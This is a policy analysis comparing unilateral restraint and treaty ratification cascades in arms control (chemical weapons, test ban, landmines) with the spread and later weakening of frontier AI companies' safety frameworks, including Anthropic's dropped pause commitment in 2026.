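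The troop cuts are the best evidence for the claim. In return, NATO agreed to negotiate over aircraft and helicopters, dropped a planned nuclear missile for Germany, and in 1990 signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Bunn and Holloway consider the cuts more important in the long run than any other measure they studied. The cuts may also have built some of the trust that made the exchange of 1991 possible. If so, making a credible sacrifice did help bring a response, but through a later and less demanding step. However, NATO made no cut of equal size. Soviet officers complained that their country had given away too much, and many conservatives who agreed with them supported the coup of 1991.

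A rival explanation fits the table better, which is that states matched restraint when they had finished modernising the weapons in question and refused when they were still building them. The United States was in the middle of a build-up in 1985 and near the end of it in 1991. Germany was expanding its fleet in 1908, and the Soviet Union wanted more biological weapons after 1969. But it is easy to decide afterwards that a programme had levelled off, and Bidgood and Revill say that the effect of weapons development on the 1991 cuts is unclear.

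Existing trust may also explain the contrast between 1985 and 1991. Bidgood and Revill conclude that rivals must already trust each other a good deal to read these gestures correctly, which would make unilateral restraint least useful where states need it most. But both trust and modernisation had changed by 1991, so the two cases cannot show which mattered more.

Economic need is a third factor. It was one reason the Soviet Union matched the 1991 cuts, but it can also lead a rival to discount a first move. Khrushchev cut Soviet forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration dismissed one of these cuts as forced on him by economic conditions and made no cooperative response.

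McDonnell studied three attempts at nuclear cooperation from the 1950s and 1960s, and found that cooperation lasts longer when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think in decades, and cheating is hard to hide. Differences in how easily cheating can be hidden may explain why some followers kept their word better than others. Instruments can detect most underground nuclear explosions from far away, and neither superpower cheated openly on its second test halt. Biological weapons work is harder to detect, because a laboratory working on anthrax looks much like one working on a vaccine.

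Bidgood and Revill advise governments to make the step costly and hard to reverse. They also recommend telling the rival privately before the public announcement, choosing a time when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, stating exactly what the step covers, carrying it out visibly even if nobody reciprocates, and connecting it to wider negotiations. Private notice is sensible, but it alone cannot explain the different results. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan the day before his announcement in 1985, while Bush informed Gorbachev only on the day of his speech in 1991. However, Bush telephoned him personally, and the two had known each other for years.

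These cases cannot settle which explanation is right, because there are few of them, each has several possible causes, and historians tend to choose cases because something interesting happened. Most also involve the same two superpowers. Rabia Akhtar, another contributor to the annex, points to India and Pakistan, which have refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without any treaty requiring it. Their restraint has survived repeated crises but has not led to a wider agreement, and both countries have continued to modernise their arsenals.

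## Case histories: early ratifiers and holdouts in arms control treaties

The superpowers made their gestures at the end of the Cold War quickly, partly because the gestures were not binding. Treaties bind their members, and a treaty's depositary, the office that keeps it, records the date each state joined. In the 1990s, three arms control treaties opened for signature within five years of one another. Much the same governments considered all three, but the treaties had different rules for entry into force, so the dates give some idea of whether states were following one another or responding to the rules.

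The dates below come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018), the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, which covers the Mine Ban Treaty.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Mine Ban Treaty |
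|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 13 January 1993 | 24 September 1996 | 3 December 1997 |
| First to ratify | Fiji, after 7 days | Fiji, after 16 days | Canada, Ireland and Mauritius, the same day |
| Fortieth state to join | 2 October 1995 | 15 July 1999 | 16 September 1998 |
| Condition for entry into force | Any 65 states, then 180 days | All of 44 named states, then 180 days | Any 40 states, then five to six months |
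| Entry into force | 29 April 1997 | Not in force | 1 March 1999 |
| United States | Ratified 25 April 1997 | Signed only | Never signed |
| China | Ratified 25 April 1997 | Signed only | Never signed |
| Russia | Ratified 5 November 1997 | Ratified 2000, revoked 2023 | Never signed |

Fiji was the first state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention and also the first to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had no chemical weapons to destroy and no nuclear tests to cancel, so its example is very unlikely to have influenced states that did.

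### Chemical weapons: a deadline and a price for missing it

States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention slowly at first, with four ratifications in 1993, 15 in 1994 and 28 in 1995. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which meant the convention would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, had not ratified, but their ratification was not required.

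This changed the US Senate's decision from whether to help create a ban to whether to stay outside one. A nonmember would have no vote when members decided how inspections would work. Its chemical companies also stood to lose business. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with nonmembers, and three years after entry into force it extended this restriction to a second group with more industrial uses. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association lobbied for the convention, and Bunn and Rhinelander point out that no important industry had a similar reason to lobby for the test ban.

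Hungary therefore had some influence on the Senate because it was the 65th state to ratify, not because it set an example. Any other state in that position would have had the same effect. Each early ratifier put pressure on the holdouts by bringing the deadline closer, whether or not it had given anything up.

The timing of the later ratifications supports this account. Twenty-two states joined during the countdown, five in its first five months and 17 in its last three weeks. The United States deposited its ratification on Friday 25 April, four days before the deadline. Five of the 17 had joined earlier that month, five others (including China) joined the same day, and six followed on Monday. Some of those six may have been waiting to see what the Senate would do, but a government can't usually complete a ratification over a weekend, so they must have prepared earlier.

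The Mine Ban Treaty also had a countdown, from its fortieth ratification to its entry into force, but states lost less by joining late. The treaty set up no organisation comparable to the OPCW and imposed no special trade restrictions on outsiders. Twenty-seven states joined during the countdown, only three of them in the last three weeks. A deadline alone therefore doesn't seem to produce a rush. The penalties for missing the deadline probably did more to bring states into the chemical weapons ban that April, although the American decision may also have drawn some in.

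Madeleine Albright, then US Secretary of State, said that American approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention had led Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan to ratify it (quoted in Cerniello 1998, *Britain, France Ratify CTB Treaty, Administration Looks to Senate*). China is a poor example because it did not wait for the Americans to finish. It deposited its ratification on the same day as the United States, although it may have expected the Senate to approve. In a declaration attached to its ratification, China called on the countries with the largest arsenals to ratify without delay (reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*).

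The other three did ratify later, all within nine days: Pakistan on 28 October 1997, Iran on 3 November and Russia on 5 November. Pakistan's main rival was India, which had ratified in September 1996 and later admitted having a stockpile. If Pakistan was following anyone, it was at least as likely to be India as the United States. Russia had a financial reason for waiting. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it put the convention aside while it sought foreign help with the cost of destroying its stockpile, and the European Union had promised some. American ratification may still have mattered to Russia, because it meant Russia would not be destroying its weapons alone.

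The Clinton administration also had to make concessions at home to ratify the convention. To get a vote, it agreed to submit two agreements with Russia on missile defence to the Senate, where they had little prospect of approval. Senate Republicans also insisted on a statement that deterring chemical attacks required the United States to reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. A foreign government looking to the United States as an example would have seen it give up chemical weapons while casting doubt on its promise about nuclear weapons.

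Three of the most important latecomers to the Chemical Weapons Convention joined after pressure or defeat. Libya acceded in January 2004, weeks after promising the United States and Britain that it would give up its weapons programmes. Iraq acceded in 2009, after an invasion had replaced its government. Syria acceded in September 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes over a chemical attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. NTI counts 193 parties to the convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

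The end of the Cold War, rather than deadlines or the example of other states, may explain much of the convention's success. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, cites the convention as a case of "flawless timing" and argues that favourable political conditions are essential to any arms control treaty. But the Cold War had been over for years by April 1997, so its end cannot explain why 17 states joined in three weeks.

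### The test ban: a veto for every named state

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it: the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel, Pakistan, and 36 others that took part in the negotiating forum and had nuclear reactors. The rule made sense because a ban that left out the states most likely to test would have missed its purpose. It also assured each nuclear power that the treaty would not bind it while a rival remained free to test.

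The drawback is that each of the 44 states has a veto. If each has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 ratify is only about 10%. A rule requiring any 35 of them would almost certainly be met.

The veto also removes the pressure that worked in the chemical weapons case, where each ratification brought closer the day when states outside the treaty would begin to lose something. Under the test ban, no such day approaches while any one named state refuses to ratify, so the other holdouts lose little by waiting. They can also use one another as an excuse. Albright expected some senators to argue that the treaty was not worth approving yet because a few holdouts would keep it from entering into force anyway. She answered that the United States should ratify to put pressure on those holdouts, but the treaty provided few means of doing so.

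Britain and France jointly ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 6 April 1998, becoming the first nuclear powers to do so. They gave up little, since both had already stopped testing. Wolfgang Hoffmann, who was setting up the treaty's monitoring organisation, said their decision would give "additional impetus" to the process, according to CTBTO's *France and United Kingdom jointly ratify the CTBT*.

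The joint deposit by Britain and France appears to explain little of the rise in ratifications of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that followed it. Eleven other states had ratified in the 18 months before the deposit, and 38 did so in the 18 months after. But ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention rose from nine to 38 at the same age, without a joint deposit by two nuclear powers. Legislatures often need two or three years to deal with a new treaty, which may explain both increases. The comparison is rough because the two treaties imposed different obligations on their members.

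The two countries also did not influence the states that mattered most. India and Pakistan, both on the list of 44, tested nuclear weapons the following month. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

The Senate's refusal did not deter many other states either. Twenty-five states ratified in 1999, 18 in 2000 and 20 in 2001. If most governments had been following the United States, annual ratifications should have fallen much further.

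Russia was the most surprising of the states that went ahead. In 1997 Bunn and Rhinelander had expected the Duma, the lower house of its parliament, to wait for the Senate, and reported that the planned expansion of NATO had made the Duma hostile to any arms control agreement with the United States. Yet the Duma approved the treaty on 21 April 2000, and Russia ratified it on 30 June, eight months after the Senate had refused. Russia gave up little by going first, because the treaty was not in force and Russia was not testing. The Duma voted three days before a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened, which may have helped Russia there. Bunn and Rhinelander had warned that states without nuclear weapons might protest at the conference about the lack of progress.

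Russia had accepted a treaty that its main rival had rejected, which is about as close as the test ban comes to a unilateral binding commitment. Neither the United States nor China has followed by ratifying, although China said when it signed in 1996 that it was ready to take "active measures" to promote ratification.

Russia later withdrew its ratification. *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*, published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, reports that parliament passed the bill on 18 October 2023 and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 2 November. Moscow blamed the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025). But the Senate had rejected the treaty 24 years earlier, which cannot explain the timing. The war in Ukraine is a likelier reason. Russia's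 departure was only partial, because it continued to cooperate with the treaty's monitoring system.

Progress toward the required ratifications has stalled. Cerniello reported six in April 1998. Russia's was the 29th, according to CTBTO's *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and Indonesia's, in February 2012, was the 36th and most recent. Russia's revocation then reduced the total to 35. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine required states still missing as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Other states continue to ratify, most recently Tonga in July 2026, but the treaty cannot enter into force without these nine.

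### Landmines: speed without the largest military powers

The Mine Ban Treaty took nine and a half months to attract 40 states, while the other two treaties took nearly three years. It was faster partly because it did not depend on any particular state joining, so governments that wanted a ban could adopt one without persuading those that did not. Many of the countries that joined also had no mines to give up.

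Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified on the day the treaty opened, which they could do only because they had prepared in advance. Many of the states that joined over the next few months had probably also decided before it opened. The order in which they ratified is therefore weak evidence of who influenced whom. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never signed.

These absences influenced some members. When Canada ratified, it declared that its forces could take part in joint operations with countries outside the treaty, even if those countries did things the treaty prohibits. Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic and Poland made similar declarations. All five are allies of the United States, which had therefore influenced how Canada, one of the first three countries to ratify, interpreted a treaty that the United States had not joined.

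Greece and Turkey, long-standing rivals, avoided the question of who should go first. Greece had signed the treaty in 1997 but said it would ratify only when it could meet certain conditions. Turkey had not signed at all. Both deposited their documents on 25 September 2003, very probably by arrangement, so neither had to trust the other to follow. This was closer to a conditional commitment than to leading by example, and it succeeded between two states that might each have waited indefinitely for the other.

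### The withdrawals of 2025–26

Five European states have since left the treaty. The dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Ceased to be a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 12 May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 12 May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
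| Latvia | 1 July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 9 January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 27 December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The five states had joined over a span of more than nine years, but all gave notice of withdrawal within eight weeks of one another. In the same period, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. It could not simply have withdrawn, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the fighting is over.

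The states in this sequence shared a threat, which may explain some or all of the apparent cascade. All five border Russia, and Finland and Poland gave security reasons for withdrawing. Poland's notice, reproduced in United Nations' *Poland* (2025), begins by condemning Russia and Belarus for aggressive conduct, including the war in Ukraine. Finland had assessed its defence needs in light of Russia's actions in Ukraine, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*. Given these dates, a statistical model of the kind described earlier would probably estimate a strong peer effect even if each government had been responding only to Russia.

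The three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal on the same day, so they must have coordinated, and none led the other two. Finland gave notice 13 days later and Poland 54 days later. Those gaps are too short to suggest that either government waited to see how the Baltic states fared, since the Baltic withdrawals did not take effect until December. The gaps may only reflect differences in parliamentary procedure.

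Norway has remained a party, although it also borders Russia and its neighbour Finland has left. So neither a Russian border nor a neighbour's exit is enough by itself to make a state leave. However, Norway's border with Russia is short and far to the north, which may make mines less useful there. No remaining member had given notice of withdrawal by August 2026. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, shortly before the first notices, and Lebanon acceded in May 2026, after the last withdrawal had taken effect.

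Leaving together could still have made the decision easier, because five states can share the criticism that one would face for withdrawing alone from a humanitarian treaty. If each of the five was willing to leave only if others did too, then exit did spread in the sense of the threshold model, because each state expected the others to leave rather than because it saw them leave first. The dates are consistent with both this explanation and five separate decisions.

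The withdrawals are clearer evidence of what happens when states commit without their main rival. For 12 to 22 years, these states gave up a weapon that Russia kept. Russia did not follow, and they withdrew once they believed they might need mines against it. Belarus had joined the treaty in 2003, but that did not reassure Poland, which complained in its withdrawal notice about Belarus's general behavior. The treaty held where members had little use for mines.

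### When the main rival never joins

When Egypt joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gave up a legal right to build nuclear weapons and accepted an obligation that was fairly hard to undo. Its neighbour and main rival, Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has never joined.

Egypt's later record suggests that this experience made it unwilling to go first again, although dates of signature cannot establish its motives. It was one of seven governments that strongly criticised the 1995 decision to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Egypt and Israel have both signed the test ban but not ratified it, and Egypt has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Israel has signed. If Egypt did draw that lesson, an unanswered commitment can make the first mover less willing to accept the next treaty, as well as failing to attract followers.

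The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme case of states renouncing weapons they don't have. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it has completely failed to bring in the main rivals.

Supporters of such treaties reply that this is the wrong test, because a treaty can stigmatise a weapon so that even governments that never join find it harder to justify using or testing it. Bennett says that treaties without any major power can still help create a taboo, but that this requires as many states as possible to join. On this view, even small states with nothing to give up are useful members, because they make the rule look universal. Bennett also notes that it is hard to tell whether a treaty created a norm or wrote down one that already existed. His findings rest on 21 interviews and ten treaties. He chose the treaties partly because many states had ratified and complied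 with them, so the sample cannot show how often a ban without the major powers fails to create a taboo.

Nuclear testing offers the best evidence that states change their conduct even when they have not ratified a treaty. The United States, China, India and Pakistan have not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, yet all four stopped testing in the 1990s. Although the treaty is not in force, its organisation has spent two decades building a network that can detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world, which has helped to make tests hard to hide.

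But the American halt came before the treaty existed, and China stopped only after completing a last series of tests. India and Pakistan had also just tested when they stopped, so they may have learned enough for the time being. The stigma against testing was not strong enough to restrain North Korea, the state that most wanted to test. It has not even signed the treaty, and it has tested several times since 2006 despite almost universal condemnation.

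The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are similarly mixed evidence. European Interest reports that Finland reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty's humanitarian aims when it left. A government would have little reason to do this if mines carried no stigma. The stigma affected how Finland explained its decision but did not keep it in the treaty.

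## AI companies: the spread and weakening of safety frameworks, 2023–2026

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. CSET interpreted the delay as a costly signal. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost, but it was probably large. Anthropic gave up most of a year of possible sales and let OpenAI establish ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as the best-known chatbot.

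No rival appears to have slowed down in response to Anthropic's delay. Google announced a competing chatbot in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day in March that Anthropic released Claude. But the delay was a weak test of whether rivals would follow, because Anthropic did not explain it publicly until the month it ended. Six months later, Anthropic took a public step that was much easier to copy.

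### From one framework to twelve

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a frontier developer. It consisted largely of if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, explained them this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

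His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get that help from it. The developer would also have to store the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

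Karnofsky presented if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while people who expect them late or never would be agreeing to little more than testing. For the same reason, a developer gives up little until a model approaches the threshold, so publishing a commitment does not show whether the company is sincere.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In its original promise, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

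OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

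METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted three frameworks in August 2024 and 12 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December). The total was still 12 in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Ten of the 12 companies, all but Magic and NVIDIA, had signed at Seoul. Six of the original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on METR's list ten months after the deadline.

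### What the later frameworks left out

METR checked each framework for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the framework | 12 | None |
| A process for updating it | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| When to run evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
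| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The frameworks became less complete as they spread. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine elements. Of the nine companies that came later, only G42, Meta and Microsoft matched them, and the later group averaged about seven. Cohere's framework had four, and it is a different kind of document because it covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes.

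Every company kept a way to revise its framework, but a third set no conditions for halting development. This fits the idea that companies copy the less burdensome parts first. Burden cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because the rarest element is thorough testing, which is much less burdensome than halting development.

The promises counted also differ in strength. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But under Google DeepMind's 2024 text, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols". Karnofsky also points out in his primer that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not specify which safeguards went with which capabilities.

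OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to continue developing only models that scored "high" or lower for risk after safeguards, and to release only those that scored "medium" or lower. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, replaced these limits with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group judges whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The old scores also depended on OpenAI's own judgement, but outsiders would have found it easier to tell when the company had exceeded a stated limit.

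### Copying or a common cause

Anthropic hoped to start what it called a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In announcing a new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) claims some success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. "A few months" fits OpenAI, which took three, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. Williams and Freund also think that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

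But the companies were getting the same advice. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies, and spent months trying to persuade them to adopt it. In *We're Not Ready*, published that year, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If the same people suggest the same policy to several companies, the first to publish may just be the quickest to agree.

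Governments also asked for these documents. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Seoul commitments then set a deadline of February 2025, and Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks that month. This resembles the rush to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, except that a company that missed the Seoul deadline lost only some reputation.

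Anthropic's example probably still mattered, at least indirectly. METR could show other companies a working framework instead of a proposal, and the Seoul commitments included thresholds, tests and a readiness to stop, much as Anthropic's policy had. OpenAI is the company most likely to have been directly influenced by Anthropic, because it published its framework before the Seoul commitments. For the companies that published in February 2025, the summit is the more likely immediate cause.

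### Clauses that depend on rivals

METR recommended an escape clause in its 2023 post introducing these policies. It suggested that a cautious company might continue development if others were racing ahead dangerously and the company had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including pressing for regulation. The company would have to admit openly that its own development was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first version had a narrow clause of this kind. According to Williams and Freund, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under the considerably broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also argue to the US government for regulation.

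OpenAI added its own clause six months later. Section 4.3 of its 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards in a given area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at either of the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

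The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed this clause could not push each other to weaken their safeguards, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. A careless third company could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own. Except for the required announcement, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

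The escape clause may therefore have spread from Anthropic to OpenAI as the framework did, or both companies may have taken it from METR. Either way, it makes a unilateral promise to pause close to a conditional one. A state that makes restraint conditional usually names the rival that must reciprocate, but any sufficiently advanced developer could release these companies from their promises.

OpenAI itself says its framework is out of date. In 2025 the company expected to revise it again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it said it was rewriting the document (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), much of which dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called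 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had required stronger safeguards for Astra, but the model appears to have reached the threshold before the company finished the revision.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the threat at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting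 around the safeguards. Each change had a plausible reason, but Anthropic was rewriting rules that it had to follow itself.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In earlier versions, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

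Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a unilateral commitment. It moved stronger security against government theft of advanced models to the list of recommendations. It also dropped a requirement that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company make a full case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In return, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

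In an appendix, Anthropic sets out how its actions will depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
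| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise to delay while in the lead is the most unilateral of these, because it doesn't require competitors to do anything. It also means Anthropic would give up no more than its lead. A company six months ahead could use those six months for safety work and then resume development.

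Anthropic's promise to match competitors applies only if there is strong evidence about every one of them. Each competitor therefore has a veto, much as each of 44 states has one over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's entry into force. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition is met.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead. Both arrangements are conditional, but when nobody knows what competitors are doing, the old default was to stop and the new one is to continue. The appendix on competitors remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

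### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

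It had also become hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies in real laboratories gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A pause based on such evidence would give other companies and governments little reason to follow.

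The most demanding safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy put enormous pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have required a damaging pause with little public benefit. He does not think staff made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is a drawback of binding commitments whose penalties depend on a company's own measurements, since they give the company a reason to measure badly.

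Karnofsky also denies that a large voluntary pause was ever a core goal. The policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and create agreement about the risks. He does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow significantly on its own because of such a policy.

In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, apparently because he doubts that these companies want mutual restraint at all. If so, a first mover faces a worse situation than the ones shown in either table in the theory section. Even a perfectly credible conditional offer would fail, because these companies would prefer a race to an agreement.

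In the policy, Anthropic blames a "collective action problem", which normally means that everyone would be better off with restraint but nobody wants to go first. This does not fit easily with Karnofsky's statement that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. The disagreement matters because better verification and conditional promises could help if companies want mutual restraint, but only governments could stop companies that do not want it.

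### The critics' answer

Many critics objected that Anthropic had presented the promise as firmer than it turned out to be. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

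Karnofsky replied that the policy had always included an escape clause and that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. He suspected there was some truth in the claims that people had relied on it, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

The texts give each side some support. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky defines an if-then commitment as including a delay where necessary, and the definition doesn't mention what competitors do. He later suggests an escape clause that covers competitors' actions. A careful reader could have found this condition, but many people evidently understood the promise as unconditional.

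Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, but no outsider can block them. As with any company policy, the main penalty for dropping the promise was embarrassment, which was not enough to stop Anthropic from doing so.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the reports and roadmaps that Anthropic introduced. A first mover can also set an example by retreating, especially if other companies had copied it before. But OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's retreat, so not all of the weakening began with Anthropic.

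Williams and Freund also argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptably high but defends continuing anyway will not have the same effect. Karnofsky expects an early pause to look like crying wolf, because the evidence of danger would still be too weak to persuade others. He does not rule out that pausing to raise the alarm could one day be the best option, but he does not want the company to commit to it in advance.

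Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but ended up more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They still think it could have made more unilateral promises without much sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They add that if Anthropic sees this as a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation.

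### Which parts spread

It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it follows one. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it had evaluated the model under its framework, but it did not publish the promised scorecard at the time. Even a company that has kept every promise may not have had to do much, if none of its models has yet crossed a threshold that requires a sacrifice.

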